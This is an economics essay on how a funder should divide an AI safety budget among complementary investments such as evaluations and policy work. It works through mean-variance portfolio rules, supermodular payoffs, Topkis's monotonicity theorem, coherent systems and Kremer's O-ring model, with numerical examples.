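# Supermodular payoffs and the allocation of money across complementary AI safety investments

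## How a safety budget is divided when investments do not interact

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including irreversible catastrophe. Governments, foundations and AI companies fund several kinds of input, such as researchers, computing power, evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and policy work. How a funder should divide a fixed budget among them depends on whether the inputs affect one another. Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the return on the other. Economists call a payoff supermodular when no input lowers the return on any other. Portfolio theory, the branch of finance people usually turn to for advice on spreading money, leaves such effects out. It is still the natural baseline because it gives the split a funder should choose if the investments do not interact.

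Let B be the budget, and let x1 and x2 be the amounts spent on investments 1 and 2, so that x1 + x2 = B. The payoff is the expected (probability-weighted) reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts a dollar value on reducing risk, starting from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that figure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is worth the cost even with no weight on future generations, although the right amount depends on how effective the spending is.

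That argument is about the size of B. How to divide B depends on the marginal return on each investment, which is the extra payoff from spending one more unit of money on it. If a unit spent on investment 2 would do more good in investment 1, the funder should move it there, and keep moving money until no move would increase the total payoff.

### The mean-variance rule

If the marginal return on each investment stays the same however much the funder spends, moving money to the investment with the highest expected return always helps, so that investment gets the whole budget. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, the paper that founded modern portfolio theory, made this point about shares and used it to reject the rule "maximise expected return". The rule never favours a diversified portfolio over putting everything in the share with the highest expected return, but investors do diversify,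 and Markowitz thought this sensible.

Markowitz's replacement favors expected return and penalizes variance, the average squared distance between an outcome and its expected value. A portfolio's variance also depends on the covariance between its returns, which is positive when they tend to be high or low together. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size that mixes railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. Sixty safety grants that all depend on future AI systems resembling today's have the same weakness.

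The 1952 paper works mostly by geometry, tracing the portfolios that have the highest expected return for their level of variance. Later textbooks fold the trade-off into one expression. Write m1 and m2 for the expected return per unit of money, v1 and v2 for the variances of those returns, cov for their covariance, and g for the funder's risk aversion, the price put on variance. Spending x1 units multiplies the return by x1 and the variance by x1 squared, so the funder maximises

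m1x1 + m2x2 − (g/2) × (v1x1² + v2x2² + 2 cov x1x2).

Whatever does not go to investment 1 goes to investment 2, so x2 = B − x1 and only one unknown remains. At the best split, a small shift of money from one investment to the other changes nothing. Setting the derivative with respect to x1 to zero gives

m1 − m2 = g × [v1x1 − v2(B − x1) + cov(B − 2x1)].

The left side is the return gained by moving one unit into investment 1. The right side is the penalty for the extra variance. Solving for x1:

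x1 = [(m1 − m2)/g + B(v2 − cov)] / (v1 + v2 − 2cov).

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two returns, which is positive unless that difference is constant. When the expected returns are equal, the term (m1 − m2)/g is zero and the formula gives the split with the lowest variance. When they differ, the split shifts towards the investment with the higher expected return, and the shift is smaller when risk aversion is higher.

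Suppose a funder has a budget of 10 to divide between two investments with expected returns of 3 and 2, variances of 1 each and a covariance of 0.5, and the funder's risk aversion is 0.2. One unit of money could be $1 million and one unit of return a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe, but the numbers are invented. The numerator is 1/0.2 + 10 × 0.5 = 10 and the denominator is 1, so x1 is 10 and x2 is 0. The whole budget goes to the first investment, even though the rule is famous for recommending diversification. This plan scores 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 20, while an even split scores 25 − 0.1 × 75 = 17.5.

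The example sits exactly on the edge. With all 10 units in investment 1, one more unit in either investment would add the same amount, 1, after the penalty. Small changes in one direction therefore bring investment 2 in, and changes in the other direction leave it out:

| Change to the example | To investment 1 | To investment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Risk aversion 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
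| Covariance 0 instead of 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Budget 20 instead of 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Risk aversion 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the formula gives 15 and −5. A negative amount would mean selling the investment short, or betting against it. Markowitz excluded short sales, and a safety funder cannot short a research programme, so the allocation is 10 and 0.

Covariance also limits how much spreading the budget can reduce variance. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called this the law of the average covariance. With the variances and covariance above, putting 10 units in a single investment gives a variance of 100. Spreading them evenly over two investments gives 75, and spreading them evenly over any number of similar ones never gives less than 50.

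The formula requires the funder to know its inputs. Markowitz suggested starting from past returns and then correcting them by judgement. A safety funder has no record of averted catastrophes to start from, and small changes in the inputs can change the split a lot. If the covariance in the example is 0.9 and the two expected returns are equal, the split is 5 and 5. If investment 1's expected return is 0.1 higher, the split becomes 7.5 and 2.5. Palomar (2024), in *Portfolio Optimization*, reports that even in finance, where data are plentiful, most practitioners modify the basic formula with heuristics or avoid it.

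### Should a safety funder penalise variance at all?

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, different teams should work from different assumptions, so that at least some of the assumptions turn out to be right. Assuming that future systems will share algorithms with present ones favours experiments on current systems, while dropping that assumption favours theoretical work. Other assumptions concern whether to specify human values explicitly or learn them from data, and whether to build AI as one system or as many separately trained parts. On this view, a line of research belongs in the portfolio if it covers assumptions that no other line covers. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose largely theoretical research was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions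 that other groups were not exploring. Krakovna also suggested a lottery among grant proposals that had passed a quality filter.

That argument does not use means or variances, and it is not obvious that the financial version carries over. An investor accepts a lower expected return to reduce variance because losing half of one's savings hurts more than gaining the same sum helps. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe may have no equivalent reason. Suppose the risk is 20%. Grant A will certainly lower it to 18%, while Grant B has an even chance of lowering it to 16% or doing nothing. Grant B has the higher variance, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 18% under either grant. A funder who cares only about whether the catastrophe happens has no reason to prefer A, and should take B if its expected reduction is even slightly larger.

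In the formula, g is zero for this funder, so all the money goes to the investment with the highest expected return, whatever the variances and covariances. Markowitz rejected this rule, but the later Markowitz paper shows why following it here need not be a paradox. Mean-variance analysis is a convenient approximation to expected utility, the average of how much each outcome matters to the person choosing, and it gives the wrong answer where the approximation is poor. When only two outcomes matter, catastrophe or none, expected utility rises linearly with the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and a penalty on variance only distorts that measure.

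A funder might still dislike variance because, for example, a foundation whose grants all fail in the same year may lose its donors. A funder that spreads its money also learns which approaches work, which raises the expected return on its later grants. This is probably the better reason to spread money, though it has nothing to do with variance. Neither reason determines a value for g, and a funder who chooses one by analogy with share portfolios gives up expected safety for a reduction in variance that nobody needs.

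### Diminishing returns

Without the variance penalty, the only general reason to spread a single round of funding across investments that do not interact is that marginal returns may fall as spending grows. If they do, the funder starts with the best project and moves to the next best once another unit of money would do more good there.

This pattern also appears in other kinds of risk reduction. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) models how to harden health facilities. The first $100 million cuts both expected economic losses and service disruption by more than half, and each later increment cuts them by less. The programme recovers its cost after about 0.11 of a comparable event at the smallest budget and about 0.60 at the largest, so it pays for itself within one event at every budget. But these figures average over all the money spent. Whether to spend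 the last dollar on health facilities or on something else depends on what that dollar adds, which is far less than what the first one added.

Suppose the marginal returns still start at 3 and 2 but fall with spending, to 3/(1 + x1) and 2/(1 + x2). (The payoffs are then 3 and 2 times the natural logarithm of one plus the sum spent.) The first half unit of money goes to investment 1, which lowers its marginal return to 2. The funder then divides the rest so that the two marginal returns stay equal. With a budget of 10, investment 1 gets 6.2 and investment 2 gets 3.8, and the marginal return on each is about 0.42. The payoff is 9.06, against 7.19 for putting everything in investment 1. Falling returns alone produce this split, since the calculation includes no variance.

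The same arithmetic supports Krakovna's argument better than hedging does. Suppose there is a 60% chance that future AI resembles today's, in which case only experimental work helps, and a 40% chance that it does not, in which case only theory helps. Both kinds of work have the same diminishing returns. The ratio of the chances is 3 to 2, so the best split is again 6.2 and 3.8. It is worth covering the less likely case because the later units spent on the likelier one achieve little. If returns did not diminish, the funder should spend everything on experimental work.

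The best split depends on the stock of each input, meaning the amount already in place, as well as on the budget. If other funders have already put 5 units into investment 1, its marginal return has dropped from 3 to 0.5, while investment 2 still offers 2. A newcomer with 10 units would then do best to put 4.2 into investment 1 and 5.8 into investment 2, while one with 3 units or fewer would do best to put everything into investment 2. If small funders reason this way, each will concentrate its money on one investment, but the field's total spending will still be spread across both.

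Returns can also rise before they fall. A researcher working alone in a new field has nobody to check results or share tools with, and the tenth colleague may add more than the second did. If so, splitting a small budget between two new fields can leave both with too few researchers to produce anything, and the funder does better to build up one of them first.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the division of AI compute without a variance penalty. A regulator divides one AI company's compute among capability research, safety research and customers to minimize the probability of catastrophe, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long progress is delayed. The less compute customers keep, the more they lose with each further unit moved to safety research, so also taking compute from capability research becomes more attractive when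 the limit on lost services is larger. With a modest limit, taking compute from customers alone, and mostly early, comes within one percentage point of the best rule tested that draws on both. Under the modest limit, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting estimate. Gan presents these as results of a scenario, and the starting probabilities are assumptions.

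### The assumption behind the baseline

Every calculation so far assumes that the return on one investment does not depend on what the funder spends on the other. Markowitz made the same assumption in a footnote, where he wrote that anticipated returns do not depend on the investor's own portfolio. This is nearly true for shares, since buying railway stock does not change what a mining company earns.

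Covariance does not capture interaction between investments. It describes whether two returns tend to be high or low together, and a funder's spending does not change it. Two investments interact when money spent on one changes the return on money spent on the other, and this effect can be strong even when their covariance is zero. For example, an evaluation that detects a dangerous ability reduces little risk if no company or regulator has to act on the result, so policy work can raise the return on testing. The payoff then needs an interaction term, in the simplest case c × x1 × x2. The 10 and 0 split in the worked example may no longer be the best, because this term is zero when investment 2 receives nothing.

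## What complementarity means and what follows from it

Inputs are complements when more of one raises the return on another, an idea that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. In *Complementarities and Systems*, an essay on how Japanese firms organise themselves, Milgrom and Roberts (1994) prefer this definition to the one from price theory, under which two inputs are complements if raising the price of one lowers the use of the other. Because Edgeworth's definition doesn't involve prices, it also covers laws, staffing rules and other things that nobody buys by the unit.

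Take the earlier case of testing for dangerous abilities and a rule that obliges companies to act on the results. Suppose the testing programme costs 2 and the rule costs 1, where cost means the good that the same money would do elsewhere. Neither reduces any risk without the other. Together they bring a reduction worth 8, so the payoffs after costs are:

| | No rule | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **No testing** | 0 | −1 |
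| **Testing** | −2 | 5 |

The return on testing is −2 without the rule and 5 − (−1) = 6 with it. The return on the rule is −1 without testing and 5 − (−2) = 7 with it. Each measure therefore raises the return on the other by 8. Complementarity is always symmetric in this way, because both increases equal 5 + 0 − (−2) − (−1). In the interaction term c × x1 × x2, c is 8 and each x is either 0 or 1.

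### Supermodular payoffs

The general definition does the same comparison for any two plans. Suppose one plan spends 3 on the first input and 1 on the second, written (3, 1), and another is (1, 4). Taking the smaller amount of each input gives (1, 1), and taking the larger gives (3, 4). The payoff f is supermodular if, for every two plans,

f(larger amounts) + f(smaller amounts) ≥ f(first plan) + f(second plan).

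If the payoff is x1 × x2, the left side is 12 + 1 = 13 and the right side is 3 + 4 = 7. Raising the first input from 1 to 3 adds 2 to the payoff when the second input is at 1, and adds 8 when it is at 4.

A smooth payoff is supermodular exactly when its cross-derivative, the rate at which the marginal return on one input changes as the other rises, is never negative. With the payoff m1x1 + m2x2 + c x1x2, the marginal return on the first input is m1 + c x2, so the cross-derivative is c. The inputs are complements if c is positive and substitutes if it is negative. With many inputs, the funder can check the condition for each pair, holding the rest fixed.

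Two inputs can be complements even if each has diminishing returns. If the payoff is the square root of x1 × x2, the marginal return on each input falls as that input increases and rises as the other increases. Two teams doing the same work are substitutes if the payoff depends only on their combined size and has diminishing returns, because the larger the first team is, the less the second adds.

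Most economic models also assume that the payoff is smooth and concave, roughly the shape of a single rounded hill. With such a payoff, a funder who finds that no small change helps has found the best plan. The supermodular inequality requires neither property, because it compares four payoffs and uses only the fact that some plans contain more than others. It therefore applies to a law, which either exists or doesn't, as well as to a sum of money. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) relied on this in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* to model factories that change equipment, product range and organisation together.

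The analyst can also choose which direction of an input counts as "more". If two inputs are substitutes, redefining the second as "less of input 2" makes the payoff supermodular. This fails for three inputs that are all substitutes for one another, since any relabelling leaves at least one pair of substitutes. Substitutes within a single input are less of a problem. For example, two evaluation teams may be substitutes for each other while evaluation as a whole complements policy work. Milgrom and Roberts show that the theory still applies to the total for each input, provided the split between the teams affects the payoff only through its effect on evaluation.

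Porter and Siggelkow (2008), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, point out that the relationship must also hold at every level of the two inputs and whatever else the firm does. In their example, a clothing chain gains more from daily deliveries if its shops also order daily, but only if the tills track sales as they happen. Testing and a duty to act on its results may likewise complement each other only where a regulator has staff who can interpret the results. A funder who has found an interaction in one country therefore can't assume it holds in another.

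### Why step-by-step funding can stop too early

With a supermodular payoff, the gain from raising all inputs together is at least the sum of the gains from raising each one alone. Raising the inputs one at a time shows why. The first increase brings the gain it would bring alone, and each later increase brings at least the gain it would bring alone, because the earlier inputs are already higher. In the table, the joint gain is 5, while the separate gains sum to −3.

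As the example shows, each change can lose money on its own even when making both changes gains money. Testing alone loses 2, and the rule alone loses 1. If each grant has to pay for itself, the funder rejects both and stays at zero. The funder has to evaluate the two together, because a pilot of testing alone would correctly show that testing achieved nothing for its cost.

The same arithmetic distorts the credit each grant gets afterwards. Once both measures are in place, removing testing would lose 6 and removing the rule would lose 7. If each grantee reports the difference its own work made, the reported gains add up to 13, although the two measures together gained only 5.

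Now suppose that one foundation would pay for testing and another for the rule, and that each counts the full benefit of 8 but only its own cost. Each does best to pay if the other pays, and to pay nothing if the other pays nothing. Both outcomes are therefore stable, but the foundations gain 6 and 7 if both pay and nothing if neither does. Economists call this a supermodular game. Milgrom and Roberts show that if every player in such a game benefits when the others do more, the stable outcome with the most activity is the best stable outcome for everybody. The foundations therefore need an agreement to start paying but not to continue, since a foundation that stopped would make itself worse off.

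Complementarity alone is no reason to fund anything. If the two measures together brought a benefit of 2 instead of 8, the bottom right cell would be −1. Each would still raise the return on the other, but the best plan would be to fund neither. Porter and Siggelkow cite a study of US firms in which job rotation and self-managed teams each lowered productivity when used alone. Each made the other more productive, but the pair had no significant effect.

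### When one return rises, every input rises

Suppose something outside the funder's control, such as a new law or cheaper computing power, raises the marginal return on one input and lowers it on none. If the payoff is supermodular, the best plan after the change contains at least as much of every input as the best plan before it. When several plans tie for best, this holds for the largest of them and for the smallest. Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott developed the underlying theory in unpublished work in the 1960s. Topkis published the theorem in 1978 in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*. Minimizing a submodular function is the same problem as maximizing a supermodular one, with the sign reversed.

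To see why, suppose the best plan before the change was (3, 4) and somebody proposes (5, 2) for afterwards. Since (3, 4) was best, raising the second input from 2 to 4 did not lower the payoff when the first was 3. Because the inputs are complements, the same increase is worth at least as much when the first is 5, and the outside change has not made it worth less. So (5, 4) does at least as well as (5, 2), and cutting the second input gains nothing. The same reasoning applies to any other plan that cuts an input.

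For a numerical case, let the payoff after costs be

x1 + x2 + 0.5 x1x2 − x1²/2 − x2²/2,

which is highest at 2 units of each input. Suppose the first term rises from x1 to 2x1. The best plan becomes 3.33 units of the first input and 2.67 of the second, although nothing has happened to the second input directly. If the funder had kept the second input at 2, the best amount of the first would have been only 3. Each increase makes the other more worthwhile, so the full response is larger than the response of one input alone.

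Total spending in this example grows from 4 to 6. The theorem applies only if raising one input never forces a cut in another, so it does not apply under a fixed budget.

Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, later found the weakest condition under which best choices always move in this way. It depends only on the sign of the gains, not their size. If an increase raises the payoff when the other inputs are low, it must still do so when they are high. A funder who can rank plans but cannot put numbers on them can therefore use this condition. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, show that it can be relaxed considerably when comparing only two situations, such as the best plan before and after a particular law passes.

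The weaker condition also avoids a measurement problem, which is that whether a payoff is supermodular depends on the scale used. Suppose an effort succeeds only if two independent parts both work, so its chance of success is p1 × p2. Raising one probability raises the return on the other, so the parts are complements. But the logarithm of the chance of success is log p1 + log p2, which has no interaction, even though it ranks every plan in the same order. A funder who wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe should look for interactions on the probability scale, and be careful with statistical studies that report them on a logarithmic scale.

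Another result in Milgrom and Roberts reverses part of the portfolio advice. Markowitz's investor gives up some return to avoid covariance, but with complements, covariance between the amounts delivered raises the expected payoff. Suppose a funder plans for 1 unit each of two inputs, but each ends up at 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the payoff is x1 × x2. If the two amounts are always equal, the average payoff is 2. If they vary independently, it is 1, because half the time one input is at 2 and the other is at 0, which makes the payoff 0.

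### Coherent systems

In the table, changing a single measure makes things worse whether we start from "neither" or "both". Each is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than its neighbours but perhaps not the best overall. Milgrom and Roberts call a pattern coherent when every part of it is the best choice given the rest. Two coherent patterns can perform very differently, and a mixture of them may do worse than either.

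Their original case was the shift from mass production to flexible manufacturing, in which firms make many products, stress quality and respond quickly to the market. These changes support one another. Equipment that switches easily between products is worth more to a firm with a broad product line, and workers trained for several jobs are worth more where the work keeps changing. That would explain why firms that made the shift successfully had to change so many things.

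*Complementarities and fit strategy, structure, and organizational change in manufacturing* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1995) uses Lincoln Electric, an Ohio maker of welding equipment, as its main example. Jackson, Schuler and Werner (2018) describe the company's employment system in *Managing Human Resources*. Lincoln has paid a bonus every year since 1934. The first came to about a quarter of wages, and recent ones have been about as large as wages. Lincoln also promotes from within and offers continuous employment. These practices could be complements. Workers who find a faster way to do a job may put somebody out of work, so a bonus for output should get more from people who do not fear being laid off. According to O'Toole, in *The Enduring Management Wisdom of Lincoln*, much of the company's growth has been abroad, often in countries whose laws rule out these practices, so it has to operate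 there without part of the system.

The Japanese case is the most detailed. Large Japanese firms rarely dismissed permanent employees and hired almost entirely at the lowest entry levels. When every major firm hires only beginners, an employee who loses a job in mid-career is unlikely to find a comparable one, and few people would take that risk without a guarantee of employment. Entry-level hiring in turn makes the guarantee easier to keep, because rivals do not poach the best people and leave the firm with the rest. Ownership and board membership also supported these practices. Employees whose skills are useful only to their own firm are exposed if the owners decide to cut their pay. They had some protection because senior managers held almost all the board seats and friendly companies held most of the shares.

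On this account, a foreign firm that copies only one of these practices should expect little benefit and may do harm. Milgrom and Roberts, writing while Japan was in a deep recession, also concluded that if economic changes forced firms to give up some elements of the system, they would also have to give up the elements that depended on those. Reform would then need to reach much further than it first seemed. They present this as an interpretation and offer no formal model of Japan. Their account explains why piecemeal copying disappointed, but bad management at the copying firms would explain it too, and tests on large samples of firms have not always found interactions between practices.

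The number of coherent patterns matters for safety funding because, if there are hundreds, even a large coordinated programme may end up in a mediocre one. Management researchers study this with performance landscapes, in which each plan is a location and its payoff is the height. Their usual model gives every choice a random contribution that also depends on other choices. With 14 yes-or-no choices, each depending on all the others, it produces 1,092 local peaks on average. Rahmandad (2019), in *Interdependence, Complementarity, and Ruggedness of Performance Landscapes*, built landscapes from interaction terms instead and found 27 peaks in the same case. When the interactions were supermodular, there were rarely more than two peaks, and the number fell as the number of choices grew.

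This simplifies the funder's problem. If all the inputs really are complements, there may be only about two plans to compare, which in the testing example are taking no measures and taking all of them.

Complementarity also affects how much is lost by misjudging the interactions between activities. Rahmandad added random errors to the interactions in 1,000 simulated landscapes, chose the plan that then looked best, and compared it with the true best. Losses were smaller where complementarity was greater, the opposite of what earlier theory had predicted. Most of this difference came from the 100 fully supermodular landscapes, however, and without them the effect on the size of the loss was no longer statistically significant.

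The peaks in these landscapes also have every input at its minimum or maximum, because the payoff changes at a constant rate as any one input rises while the others are held fixed. Rahmandad then added diminishing returns to landscapes with a mixture of complements and substitutes. When the diminishing returns were about as strong as the interactions, 70% of the peaks still had every input at one of its limits. When they were four times as strong, a third of the peaks did. Intermediate amounts become normal only when diminishing returns clearly outweigh the interactions.

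### Why the payoff stops being a single hill

Equalising marginal returns works for investments that do not interact, but it can fail badly for complementary ones. Suppose the payoff is x1x2 − x1 − x2 and the funder can spend between 0 and 4 on each input. The marginal return is x2 − 1 on the first input and x1 − 1 on the second, so both are zero at (1, 1), and a funder seeking equal marginal returns would stop there. The payoff at that point is −1, whereas spending nothing gives 0 and spending 4 on each input gives 8. At (0, 0) both marginal returns are −1, so a funder who starts there and considers only the next unit of spending will never spend anything.

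This payoff is not concave, and the same thing happens whenever complementarity is strong and widespread enough. In the earlier example, each input had diminishing returns worth −x²/2 and each pair had an interaction c. If the funder raises n inputs together, the diminishing returns grow in proportion to n, but the number of pairs grows roughly with n². The payoff from raising everything together accelerates once c × (n − 1) is greater than 1. That takes an interaction above 1 with two inputs, but only above 0.1 with eleven. With the example's interaction of 0.5, the payoff is concave for two inputs but not for four.

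A funder who looks at pairs of inputs may therefore find only mild interactions, each too weak to upset the usual method, even though that method fails for the payoff as a whole. Comparing a few whole programmes of different sizes is then safer than adjusting one grant at a time. When the payoff accelerates in this way, the best programme will usually be as large as money or the number of qualified people allows.

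### Balance within a project, inequality between projects

Strong complementarity also affects how a funder should distribute good people and good tools among projects. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, models a product that requires several tasks, where a mistake in any one of them can ruin it. A worker's quality is the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, and output is proportional to all the workers' qualities multiplied together. The model also assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one.

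Suppose there are two projects with two parts each, and the available parts have qualities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The last row of the table shows the result if the same total quality could be spread evenly.

| Arrangement | Project 1 | Project 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| One good and one poor part in each | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All four parts at 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

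Matching like with like gives a higher total payoff because the cross-derivative is positive. Replacing a 0.5 part with a 0.9 part adds 0.36 to a project whose other part is at 0.9, but only 0.20 to one whose other part is at 0.5. So in Kremer's market, firms that already have skilled workers in the other jobs bid the most for the next skilled worker. Kremer suggests this is one reason secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at local law offices.

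A single project produces more when its parts are of equal quality. Two parts at 0.7 multiply to 0.49, while parts at 0.9 and 0.5, which have the same total quality, multiply to 0.45. Across projects, though, one strong project and one weak one produce more than two average ones. On this model, a foundation with two excellent teams, one in evaluation and one in security, should send both to the same AI company.

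Weak parts also lower the return on improving the other parts. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of two tasks throughout an economy cuts both output and the return on quality in all the other tasks by 75%, so people doing those other tasks have less reason to train. A safety funder would see this as disappointing results from sound grants.

When tasks are done in sequence and workers can catch mistakes along the way, the best people should do the last tasks, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. If the same holds for AI development, a funder with only one outstanding team should assign it to the final checks before release.

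These conclusions depend on adding the values of the projects. Kremer's firms sell separate products, so a strong project is worth having even if another one fails. AI safety may be different, because good work at one company does not undo a catastrophe at another. If the numbers in the table are chances of avoiding catastrophe and both companies must avoid it, the funder should multiply the two projects' values instead. Matching like with like then gives 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.20, and the mixed arrangement gives exactly the same result, 0.45 × 0.45. Bringing all four parts to 0.7 gives 0.24, the best of the three.

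## How an interaction changes the mean-variance split

The mean-variance rule leaves out interactions, but one extra term puts them in. Let c be the amount by which a unit spent on either investment raises the return on each unit spent on the other. The funder then maximises

m1x1 + m2x2 + c x1x2 − (g/2) × (v1x1² + v2x2² + 2 cov x1x2).

The covariance already enters this expression as a multiple of x1x2, namely −g × cov. Adding c gives −g × (cov − c/g). An interaction of c therefore changes the split exactly as a fall of c/g in the covariance would. The earlier formula still works if the funder replaces cov with cov − c/g:

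x1 = [(m1 − m2)/g + B(v2 − cov + c/g)] / (v1 + v2 − 2cov + 2c/g).

In the earlier example the expected returns were 3 and 2, the variances 1, the covariance 0.5, the risk aversion 0.2 and the budget 10, and the whole budget went to investment 1. Interactions change the example as follows:

| Interaction c | Covariance with the same effect | To investment 1 | To investment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.75 | 10 | 0 |
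| 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | −4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

An interaction of 0.05 is small: 10 units of investment 1 raise the return on investment 2 from 2 to 2.5. This is enough to move some money into investment 2 because, without the interaction, investment 2 was at the threshold of receiving any. As c grows, the split approaches 5 and 5, because x1x2 is largest when the two amounts are equal.

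With c at 0.1, the split and the score (21.25) are the same as with zero covariance and no interaction, but the expected return is 29.4 instead of 27.5 and the variance is 81 instead of 62.5. The interaction raises the payoff, while zero covariance lowers the variance, and the two changes happen to add the same amount to the score.

An interaction can also have a stronger effect than any possible covariance. When both variances are 1, the covariance can't be lower than −1, but an interaction above 0.3 has the same effect as a covariance below −1. Above 0.3, the score from an even split rises faster than the budget, which no combination of ordinary shares can achieve. Estimating c requires varying the spending, because past returns on a fixed split contain no information about it.

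### The budget at which spreading starts to pay

The equivalence depends on the funder's risk aversion, g. Halving g doubles the fall in covariance equivalent to a given interaction, and that fall grows without limit as g approaches zero. The equivalence no longer helps when g is zero, which is the value that suits a funder who cares only about whether a catastrophe happens.

That funder's payoff is m1x1 + m2x2 + c x1x2. Replacing x2 with B − x1 and setting the derivative to zero gives

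x1 = B/2 + (m1 − m2)/(2c).

With returns of 3 and 2, an interaction of 0.25 and a budget of 10, the payoff is highest when investment 1 gets 7 and investment 2 gets 3. That payoff is 32.25, compared with 30 for putting everything in investment 1 and 31.25 for an even split. The variances and the covariance don't affect this allocation.

The formula applies only when it gives investment 1 less than the whole budget, which requires cB > m1 − m2. Moving the first unit into investment 2 loses the difference in returns, m1 − m2, which is 1 here, but gains c for every unit already in investment 1, or about cB in total. With c = 0.25, the move is worthwhile only if the budget is above 4.

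| Budget | To investment 1 | To investment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 100 | 52 | 48 |

Above the threshold, every extra unit of money is divided equally between the two investments. Investment 1 keeps a constant lead of 4 units (the gap in returns divided by c), so its share falls towards half as the budget grows. A small funder and a large one can therefore agree about every number in the problem and still be right to divide their budgets in different proportions.

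The payoff depends on the field's total stock of each input, so each funder should move the totals towards a lead of 4 for input 1. If other funders have already put 10 units into input 1 and nothing into input 2, a newcomer with 3 units should put all of them into input 2. If the stocks are 5 and 1, even a very small newcomer should split its money equally. The threshold of 4 applies only when neither input has any funding yet.

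### A test for whether to spread

The term c x1x2 is convenient because neither input has increasing or diminishing returns of its own. Most inputs have one or the other, so complementarity alone usually does not determine whether to spread money across both.

If two inputs enter the payoff in the same way and the budget is split evenly, moving a small amount t from one to the other changes the payoff by about t²(a − c). Here a is each input's own second derivative, the rate at which its marginal return changes as the funder spends more on it, and c is the cross-derivative. The even split is a local best if c is larger than a. If c is smaller, moving a little money in either direction raises the payoff.

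Compare two payoffs, x² + y² + xy and x² + y² + 3xy. Both are supermodular, and in both each input has increasing returns, with an own second derivative of 2. The cross-derivative is 1 in one payoff and 3 in the other. With a budget of 10, the results are:

| Split | x² + y² + xy | x² + y² + 3xy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 and 4 | 76 | 124 |
| 5 and 5 | 75 | 125 |

Because x + y is always 10, x² + y² equals 100 − 2xy. The payoff x² + y² + xy is therefore 100 − xy, and x² + y² + 3xy is 100 + xy. Under the first payoff, the even split is the worst one, even though the inputs are complements. If the interaction term is 2xy, every split gives 100.

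Spreading the budget doesn't require complementarity either. In the payoff 30(x + y) − x² − y² − xy, the inputs are substitutes because each lowers the marginal return on the other. But each lowers its own marginal return twice as fast. With a budget of 10, the payoff is 200 + xy, which is highest when the budget is split evenly. Two evaluation teams with overlapping work could be like this. Each would make the other a bit less useful, but funding both would still be better than doubling the size of one.

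Economists who study why firms make several products separate these causes in a similar way. In *Measurement and Sources of Economies of Scope*, Chavas and Kim express the gain from combining activities as the sum of four parts. One is complementarity, and the others reflect economies of scale, the convexity of the technology (roughly, diminishing returns) and outputs that act as catalysts.

The test is local, so a split that passes it may still give a lower payoff than a distant one. With the payoff x⁴ + y⁴ + 13xy and a budget of 2, each input's own second derivative at the even split is 12 and the cross-derivative is 13. The even split gives 15, which is more than nearby splits give, but putting everything in one input gives 16. Where returns rise steeply, the funder should also check the payoff from putting the whole budget in one input.

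When the inputs differ, the funder looks for the split that equalizes their marginal returns, then checks that twice the cross-derivative exceeds the sum of the two own second derivatives. In the mean-variance formula, this condition means that the denominator is positive. The condition fails when c is sufficiently negative. In the worked example, the denominator reaches zero at c = −0.1, and for any lower c the best split under the rule is one of the two extremes.

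The test also limits the earlier warning about equalising marginal returns. Complementarity makes equal marginal returns a better guide to dividing a fixed sum but a worse guide to choosing the sum. In the payoff x1x2 − x1 − x2, the funder who equalised marginal returns stopped at 1 unit of each input, which is the best way to divide a total of 2, but 2 was the wrong total.

### What a fixed budget does to the theory

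Under Topkis's theorem, a higher return on one input raises the best amount of every input, but the theorem does not apply when the budget is fixed.

In the example with a budget of 10 and a 7 and 3 split, suppose the return on input 1 rises from 3 to 3.5. The best split becomes 8 and 2. Input 2 loses money even though the inputs are complements and input 2 is no less useful than before. The marginal return on the whole budget rises from 3.75 to 4. The budget would have to be 12 for the best split to keep 3 units in input 2.

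The proof fails because it combines two plans by taking the larger amount of each input, and the combined plan may exceed the budget. With a budget of 10, the plans (7, 3) and (3, 7) are both affordable, but combining them gives (7, 7), which costs 14.

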